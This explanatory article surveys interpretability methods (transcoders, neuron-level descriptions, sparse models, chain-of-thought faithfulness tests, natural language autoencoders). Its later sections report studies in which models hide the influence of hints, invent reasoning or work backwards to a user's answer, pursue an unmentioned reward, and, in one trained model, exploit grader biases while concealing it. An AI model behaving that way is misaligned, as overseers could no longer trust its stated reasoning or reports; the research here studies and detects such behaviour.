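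| Features ablated | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 most neuron-like | 75.2% |
| The other 24 | No noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

The paper treats the other 24 features as artefacts of training because ablating them alone had no effect. But ablating them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by a further 45 points. They may therefore be redundant, like the second sub-circuit in the earlier OR example.

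Transcoder features can detect specific word pairs better than neurons can. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they chose the unit that best separated texts with the pair from similar texts without it, then checked whether the text that activated the unit most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of pairs when the units were transcoder features and for almost none when they were neurons. The advantage depended on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for one type of transcoder, 2.6% for another and 0.6% for neurons.

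Another example comes from a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons were active in layer 22. One responded to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding tokens such as "red" and "ted". A transcoder had a feature whose strongest activations were all on "red", and its decoder direction was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' directions:

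0.68 × (red or transparent) + 0.38 × (colours) + 0.15 × (a neuron for "rid" and "rip") + 0.09 × (a neuron for "R")

This combination had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's direction, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The feature describes more simply what the neurons have in common on this prompt, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features as units of its own.

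Transcoders can recover a layer's true units when only a few of them are active at a time. *Sparse Transformer* tests this in a model designed so that each MLP output is a sum of vectors from a few active neurons. The average cosine similarity between the true vectors and their closest matches was 52.6% higher for a transcoder than for an SAE trained on the layer's outputs, and the transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower. The true units in this model are its neurons, so the result also fits the finding that transcoders are best at copying neurons.

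## Reading the model's own neurons, and training models to have cleaner ones

An explanation can avoid the weaknesses of a replacement model by using the original model's neurons. Their activations and output vectors are part of that model, so they leave no reconstruction error and do not depend on a second network's random seed, sparsity penalty or training text.

But an explanation must also describe each neuron in words, and the description can be wrong. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a neuron that promotes the output "John" in text about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. As Shone and Dunlap point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), an automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. An explanation that relied on this description would correctly identify the neuron as a cause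 of the output without revealing what the neuron does. Explanations can also leave out neurons that affect the output, and attention layers have no neurons to read.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that circuits made of neurons can be about as small as circuits made of features. Many of the transcoder features that reappear when a transcoder is retrained with a new seed are also copies of neurons. Neither finding shows how many concepts a neuron responds to.

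### Related meanings in one neuron

Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on *Zoom In*, now thinks they misread its main examples. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that most neurons in modern models are understandable and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

One of the examples is the neuron that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes that it detects a V shape common to both, according to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Another is a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it. He reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

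He also retrained InceptionV1 with more recent architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the new version were. Smaller versions had more general neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. Under the superposition hypothesis, we would expect the smaller versions to have more neurons that respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

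Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training that are related to its existing ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

If this is right, it explains how a neuron acquired its meanings and makes them easier to list, but the neuron is still not monosemantic. Someone who knows only that the neuron was active cannot tell whether the text contained "iy" or "do it yourself", and an explanation may need to include that information.

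His estimate for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B and counts the positive and negative poles of each gated neuron separately. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream when its activation is positive and subtracts it when negative, and the two poles can have different meanings. Counting them separately is reasonable because the sign of the activation shows which pole is active.

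Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what qualifies as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The 90% figure is far higher than the 1.7% of neurons that Bills and colleagues found interpretable by their most generous measure, but the models, tools and criteria all differ.

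### What Goodfire's measurements show

A companion paper from the same company, Goodfire, gives more systematic evidence. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested how much the model depends on weak activations. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, it would rise by 0.058, and the probability of the correct token would fall by about 6% on average. This is good evidence that strong activations carry most of what the model needs for ordinary text. But a small average rise can include large failures on a few tokens. If the loss rose by 5.8 on one token in a hundred and didn't change on the rest, the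 average would also rise by 0.058.

The result concerns coverage and doesn't show whether each neuron has one meaning, because a rarely active neuron can still respond to unrelated concepts. Tigges and colleagues examined meaning by tracing which earlier neurons drove an activation and which later ones used it, then grouping these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect. This is a better test than comparing the texts that activate a neuron, because it accounts for how the model uses the activation. But the number of modes depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same mode, and they accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

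AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Three tests measured how good the descriptions were.

In the detection test, a judge model given the neuron's description distinguished passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. An overly broad label could also pass this test, as with the "red 1960s car" feature.

In the **simulation** test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. The researchers ablated the neuron, which raised the loss, and then put the predicted activations in its place. This reversed 73% of the increase that could be reversed. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.12 and at most 0.10 of that can be reversed, a score of 73% means that the simulation reversed 0.073, or 61% of the total increase. This is the most informative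 of the three tests for faithfulness, because it weights errors in the description by their effect on the model.

A model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that a description captures what activates a neuron most, but it could still omit other things the neuron responds to. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes, and a description that omitted tornadoes would still be enough to write text that activates it strongly.

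All this evidence is mainly about strong activations. According to Tigges and colleagues, most of a neuron's influence comes from the 6% of its activations that are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The ablation result partly justifies ignoring most of the others. That justification would be weaker when explaining a rare behaviour that contributes little to the average loss.

### What neurons add to the residual stream

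A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still have a single effect on the output. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to a hacking tool and a Gospel, which have little in common apart from the name. Shone and Dunlap therefore studied what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

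Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. An explanation of how the model recalls the fact could therefore be readable but would have to be long.

Neurons also proved useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they add, without training anything new. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they were about as good as trained methods. This is better than many SAE features have done, and it suggests that descriptions covering both a neuron's inputs and outputs are accurate enough for some purposes.

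### Replies to the case for neurons

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from a single model and excludes part of each layer. In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) explained that Goodfire's researchers kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token, but removed none from another expert that processes every token. With that expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs only 12% of them to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

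The same reply measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within that limit. In each family of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
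| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Nobody could read an explanation with 286,000 terms, even if every neuron had one meaning. But these totals cover everything the model does with a token, and an explanation of one behaviour may need far fewer neurons.

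The router may also make neurons in MoE models look cleaner than they are, because an expert's neurons only receive the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two MoE models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Sorting a neuron's inputs can therefore make it seem specialised. This check has not yet been run on the model that Goodfire studied, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

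Another objection concerns the texts Goodfire used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents these were, because people want explanations most when a model is given something new. testingthewaters also suggested further tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens that cause strange behaviour, and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary text could fail on any of these.

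Some researchers accept superposition but doubt that it occurs in MLP neurons. Linsefors argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) that models probably use something like it in the residual stream, where the need to compress is much greater. If each MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, a 30-layer model has 120 neurons writing to the stream for every dimension. She also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits. Finally, when researchers split a model's weights into simpler components, they found fewer active components in the MLP layers than neurons. If she is right, researchers could read MLP layers neuron by neuron but would still need a way to separate the overlapping signals in the stream.

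*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also gives the views of three sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture significantly. Cammarata says it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Hilton could be right even if most neurons have good descriptions, because describing each part does not explain how millions of parts work together.

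### SoLU and hidden information

If a model's neurons are not clean enough, researchers can try to train a model with cleaner ones. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual function σ in the MLP layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives most of the total to the largest. A concept with its own neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a concept spread over several neurons becomes weaker. This should encourage the model to give each important concept its own neuron. A normalisation step follows, which subtracts the average and rescales the result to a standard size. With four neurons, this gives:

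| Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| One strong neuron: (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| A weak pattern: (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| One strong neuron and a weak pattern: (4, 1, 1, 0) | (3.58, 0.04, 0.04, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60) |

Raters who did not know which model each neuron came from found that more of the neurons in SoLU models looked interpretable. But a model can still use concepts that have no neuron of their own, as the second row shows. SoLU makes the pattern in that row about ten times weaker than the strong neuron, but normalisation restores it. The pattern nearly disappears only when a strong neuron is active at the same time, as in the third row.

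Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations would miss these patterns. *Sparse Transformer* cites SoLU as a case where weaker activations can hide polysemantic neurons without eliminating them. The same concern applies to Goodfire's descriptions of strong activations, although Goodfire did measure what happens when the weak ones are absent.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach limits the connections between units. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while keeping nearly all the models' weights at zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. For example, if half the weights may stay, the row (0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.02) becomes (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0). They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero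 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be non-zero.

A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few places, so spreading a concept over many neurons uses up many of the model's limited connections. The researchers tested this with 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the task loss below a target under mean ablation. The sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those of a dense model with the same overall loss. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

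The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections, and its main steps are easy to follow:

1. One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive on any opening quotation mark. A second is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
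3. A positive signal makes the model write a double mark, and a negative one makes it write a single mark.

Here the account uses the model's own units and covers every connection in the circuit, so it comes much closer to mechanistic faithfulness than an ablation score does. It holds for the task's sentences, but on the full range of training text, only some of the nodes still had exactly one meaning.

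A second circuit led to a correct prediction about new inputs. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 on an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Input | Average | Brackets the model writes | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|
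| Flat list, 10 tokens | 1/10 = 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Nested list, 10 tokens | 2/10 = 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Flat list after a comment with an extra bracket, 11 tokens | 2/11 = 0.18 | 2 | 1 |
| Nested list, 20 tokens | 2/20 = 0.10 | 1 | 2 |

Gao and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in the whole model, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a high faithfulness score, because a wrong account of the circuit would have been unlikely to predict such specific errors. But their account leaves out 11 of the circuit's attention channels and 48 of its neurons, and they doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

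A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, sparser weights make circuits smaller but predictions worse. Increasing the model's size while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improves both, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect the method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones. Circuits for more complex tasks still contain polysemantic nodes.

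### Bridges to dense models

To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with "bridges". Each attention layer and each MLP layer has a bridge before it, with an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that does the reverse. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also rewards matching the dense model's final prediction when a computation starts in one model and crosses a bridge to the other.

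Researchers can then make a change in the sparse model, where they know what a unit represents, and translate it into a change in the dense model. Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's signal to its value for a single quotation mark. The translated change sharply raised the probability that the dense model would close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second task, the models had to write a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". Changing the relevant signal had the expected effect on the dense model, but the effect was weaker than in the first task.

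These early results from a four-layer model suggest that the dense model has a similar variable for the type of quotation mark, but they do not show that it goes through the same steps. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. An explanation that crosses a bridge therefore loses the main advantage of reading a model's own units, because the sparse model is a replacement model and may compute the same output differently.

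### A language model with known units

*Sparse Transformer* limits activations instead of weights. Its main model, trained on short children's stories, has five layers of 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight strongest activations in each layer for each token. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples, descriptions of its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.667 for a dense model with the same number of neurons. The improvement therefore came from sparsity rather than the extra neurons.

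This kind of sparsity also costs less than sparse weights. Across 35 models, the loss was roughly proportional to

(number of neurons)^−0.038 × (number active)^−0.015

so reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. Nobody has shown that this holds for larger models or for text more varied than children's stories.

Clean neurons did not guarantee complete circuits. The scores here are shares of the probability that the whole model gives the correct word:

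| Word to predict | Neurons needed for a faithfulness of 0.95 | Completeness at that size |
|---|---|---|
| "table" | 19 | 0.01 |
| "eat" | 11 | 0.20 |
| "treasure" | 12 | 0.61 |
| "mirror" | 3 | 0.91 |

The three neurons for "mirror" are like one sub-circuit in the earlier OR example, because other neurons can do the same job. With 20 neurons per circuit, the median completeness was 0.12.

In the same model, a transcoder recovered a layer's neurons better than an SAE did when both had the correct number of features and the correct number active. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and that of the closest feature was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also did better with other levels and types of sparsity.

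The SAE's failure is striking because every output of this layer is a sum of eight or fewer of the neurons' vectors, which is the structure an SAE is designed to find. Those vectors were the correct dictionary, but training did not find them. Even for the transcoder, only about half of a typical feature's squared length lies along the neuron it matches best (0.709² ≈ 0.50). For a model whose neurons are already clean, reading them directly is more faithful than training either kind of substitute.

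The same model provides some evidence that networks fold unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, contrary to Cammarata's view. The researchers trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer with 8,192. For each dense neuron, about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons accounted for 80% of the associated activity. The four that contributed most to one dense neuron concerned parts of the body, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time.

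Original neurons that were often active together tended to share dense neurons, so the mixing was not entirely arbitrary. The dense layer also learned only to copy another layer's outputs, whereas neurons in an ordinary language model develop while the whole model learns to predict text. The experiment shows that compression can produce neurons with unrelated meanings, but not how often ordinary training does so.

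## Explanations in words: stated reasoning and descriptions of activations

People can read neurons, features and circuits only once someone has labelled them, but other explanations are in ordinary language from the start. Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a method from May 2026 trains a copy of a model to describe the model's activations in text. Such explanations are plausible because they read well, but they can still be wrong about the model's computation.

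### Chain-of-thought reasoning

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes between a question and its answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408" before answering 408. Writing out the steps often improves accuracy, because later steps can use earlier results. Unlike the label of a feature, the text is therefore part of the computation as well as an account of it.

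A model's chain of thought can still be a bad account of how the model reached its answer. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, whether or not the account is accurate. A model might settle on an answer before it writes anything, or leave out something that influenced it. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but the models often did not mention them. Even so, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed explicitly treat chain of thought as an interpretability technique.

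Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, applied several existing tests to Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Four of the tests altered the written reasoning and measured how much the model's score for its answer changed, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Change to the reasoning | Average change in the answer's score |
|---|---|
| Cut it off early | 0.65 |
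| Replace it with meaningless symbols such as dots | 0.65 |
| Add a mistake to one step | 0.40 |
| Paraphrase the beginning | −0.04 |

The answer clearly depended on the text, and more on its meaning than its wording. A fifth test made the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step at a time. The answer changed for only 22% of the steps, so the model did not need most of them individually. This does not prove that the other steps were false, since either of two steps could be enough to produce the answer, like the sub-circuits in the earlier OR example.

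### Features copied from one prompt to another

These tests treat the model as a black box. If SAE features are monosemantic, researchers should be able to use them to check whether the concepts in the written reasoning are the ones the model used.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, tried this on Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B with school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They presented each problem in two prompts, once on its own and once after three examples with step-by-step solutions. They recorded the residual stream at layer 2 on the last token of the prompt and trained a separate SAE for each type of prompt. They then copied the values of some features from the run with examples into the run without them, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

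In Pythia-2.8B, copying two features raised the answer's log-probability by more than 2.5 with one dictionary size and more than 3.2 with another. Copying more features reduced these gains to about 1.8 and 2.4. If these are natural logarithms, a gain of 2.4 makes the answer about 11 times as likely. In Pythia-70M, copying features lowered the log-probability by up to about 8 with the first dictionary size and 3 with the second.

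The worked examples also made the residual stream sparser in both models, with more of its coordinates close to zero. The difference was larger in Pythia-2.8B, though Chen and colleagues report it only in graphs. This measure can mislead because it uses a fixed threshold. Suppose a coordinate counts as active above 0.16. The activation (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) then has three active coordinates, but halving it to (0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05) leaves only one, even though the coordinates keep the same proportions.

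In the larger model, feature labels were slightly better with worked examples. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.056 with the examples and −0.013 without them, a statistically significant difference. In Pythia-70M, the averages were 0.018 and 0.016. All four averages are close to zero, so the typical label was almost no help in predicting a feature's activations.

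Pythia-2.8B therefore had both clearer features and stronger causal effects than Pythia-70M. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the features with better labels had larger effects. In Pythia-2.8B, randomly chosen features often raised the log-probability more than the features that differed most between the two prompts. Chen and colleagues conclude that useful information is spread over many features.

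The random features' success may have a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues point out that the activations of two separately trained SAEs are not directly comparable. Feature 7 might represent division in one SAE and people's names in the other, so copying its value across would not copy the concept of division.

The experiment also reveals little about faithfulness, although Chen and colleagues interpret it as evidence that chain of thought makes reasoning more faithful in larger models. Neither model had written any reasoning when the researchers recorded its activations, so there was no text to compare with the computation. The worked examples may have helped partly by showing what an answer looks like.

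### Shared features and their effects

Wang and colleagues used the same SAE for both runs, and had the model write its own reasoning. They tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, layer by layer:

1. Ask for the answer straight away, and record the residual stream at the point where the model answers.
2. Have the model write its reasoning first, and record the residual stream at the same point.
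3. Find the features that are active in both recordings.
4. Subtract these features from the first recording and measure Δp, the fall in the probability of the answer.

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, Δp is 0.6. Wang and colleagues treat a large Δp as evidence of faithfulness, because it means concepts active after the written reasoning also support the direct answer. They included only questions where the two answers agreed.

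On average, 33–75% of the features active in the direct run were also active after written reasoning. The overlap is greater when strong features count for more. In Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, the feature activations from the two runs had a cosine similarity of 0.91, but the average drop in the answer's probability (Δp) was only 0.145. These numbers are on different scales, since Δp cannot exceed the answer's original probability, so comparing individual questions is more informative. Of the questions with above-median similarity, 54% also had an above-median Δp, compared with 50% expected by chance. The degree to which two runs share concepts therefore barely predicts how much the answer depends on those concepts.

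To check that the shared features were special, Wang and colleagues also removed other features from the direct run. The values of Δp on LogiQA, averaged over layers, were:

| Model | Shared features | Random unshared features | Strongest features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.145 | 0.068 | 0.156 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.197 | 0.034 | 0.222 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.356 | 0.035 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.512 | 0.178 | 0.530 |
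| Qwen3-8B | 0.642 | 0.172 | 0.678 |

The random features are a weak control. Each model had fewer unshared features than shared ones on average (about 4 against 13 in Llama-3.1-8B), so there were often too few unshared features to match the number of shared ones removed. GSM8K allows a fairer comparison, because four of the models had more unshared features than shared ones on it. In those four, removing the shared features had roughly two to seven times the effect of removing random ones, so the shared features do matter more.

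The last column shows that removing the same number of the strongest features had almost the same effect, perhaps because the two sets mostly overlapped. The shared features may therefore matter because they are strong rather than because the reasoning uses them.

Some shared features may also have reflected the format of the questions. When Wang and colleagues left in place any feature that was shared on more than 90% of questions, the effect did not shrink in either Qwen model, but fell to 30% of its original size in Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA. Δp also depended on the choice of layer, differing by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of SAE mattered less, since Δp for individual questions in Gemma-2-2B correlated above 0.8 between the original SAE and wider or sparser ones.

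The labels of shared features did not always match what the model wrote. For a question about the decline of Chinese folk art, the shared features in Gemma-2-9B included one labelled as examination-style text and translations from Chinese, which the quoted reasoning does not mention. If that label is right, the format of the question may have influenced the answer without being mentioned in the explanation.

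### Should reasoning use the same concepts?

A more serious problem is that written reasoning can properly change the computation. Two invented cases show how the test could give the wrong verdict in either direction:

| | Multiplication | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The model recalls that 17 × 24 = 408 | The model picks B because it contains a familiar name |
| After written reasoning | The model adds 340 and 68, and gets 408 | The model picks B because of the name, but writes a legal argument for it |
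| Features in common | Few | Many |
| Verdict of the test | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| Is the written reasoning faithful? | Yes | No |

In the first case, the model did exactly what it wrote, but the test would penalise it for not doing the same without writing. In the second, both answers have the same cause, which the stated reasoning omits.

Restricting the test to questions where the two answers agree adds to the problem. Wang and colleagues did this to avoid confusing faithfulness with the accuracy gained from reasoning. But the restriction excludes every question on which the reasoning changed the answer, and those are the questions where it most likely mattered. They say they measure whether important features recur between the two runs, and do not claim to have settled what faithfulness is.

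On Llama-3.1-8B, Δp also agreed only weakly with the other tests. Its rank correlation was about 0.10 with tests that alter the written reasoning and 0.25 with the test based on unlearning. Wang and colleagues expected this because the tests measure different things. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means a high score on one test is not enough to support a general claim that a model's reasoning is faithful.

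A more direct test would be to edit the written steps. If we change "340" to "350" in the text and the model then answers 418, the answer depends on that step. This doesn't show where the 340 came from, and to learn that we need to examine the computation behind the step.

### Three arithmetic problems

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the attribution graphs described earlier. They compared three pieces of written arithmetic with the paths in the graphs:

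| Problem | What the model wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 | The correct value, 0.8 | A path that computes the square root of 64 |
| The cosine of 23,423 | A value it said came from a calculator, which it did not have | No sign of a calculation |
| Five times the same cosine, after the user had suggested the answer 4 | That the cosine is 0.8 | A path from the user's 4 back to the 0.8 needed to produce it |

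The written reasoning was genuine in the first case, invented in the second, and worked backwards in the third. The cosine of 23,423 (in radians) is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.8. Someone who saw only the text of the third answer would think the model had independently confirmed the user's result.

These cases are the best evidence that monosemantic features can help check stated reasoning. The researchers could compare the text with the computation only because they could tell which features represented the user's number, the coming multiplication and the intermediate result. The comparison also doesn't require the model to compute the same way with and without written reasoning.

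The evidence is strongest in the third case, where the researchers could find a path and test it by intervention. It is weaker in the second case because they relied on not finding a path, and a cross-layer transcoder can miss steps that the model takes. Three examples also cannot show how often Claude's reasoning is genuine.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations without using features at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three Claude models. An NLA has two parts, each a modified copy of the model under study:

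1. The **verbalizer** receives an activation h in place of one token's vector in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The **reconstructor**, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads the description and predicts the activation, giving ĥ.

Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when ĥ is closer to h. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

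FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. The NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always predicted the average.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, both parts are first trained on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of those summaries. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so there was little sign of a private code.

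The words in a description are not monosemantic. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a financial institution, and readers tell which is meant from context. An NLA can therefore offer a readable explanation without a fixed dictionary, and it can express combinations for which an SAE has no feature. However, it describes the activation at only one layer, not how the model computes one activation from another.

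### What the descriptions are good for

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tested the NLAs on information they could expect an activation to contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tended to end the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the description to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house".

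In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and steered as before, odd answers became much more common, although the edit did not name an odd number. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

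In a third case, features were used to test a hypothesis from an NLA about how a model had reached its answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this hypothesis. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" that was active on the original question outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result.

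NLAs did better than SAEs at finding a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known biases in the model that graded its answers, and to conceal this. An AI agent then investigated the trained model without access to the data that had taught it this motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. An SAE revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. This is a problem of coverage, since the features in a dictionary can be monosemantic even if it has no feature for the motive.

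### False statements

Descriptions from NLAs contain many false statements. In the rabbit example, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (summer 2026) reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the text were accurate 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named people or things, and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the overall rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. They therefore look for themes that recur in the descriptions of several tokens, because recurring claims are more often true.

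Claims about the model's processing are harder to check than claims about a text. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. NLAs are also slow because describing each activation takes hundreds of tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

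*How robust are natural language autoencoders* directly tested whether good reconstructions need true descriptions. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries Claude had deliberately made false.

| Starting summaries | FVE after training | Claims that were true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.7% |

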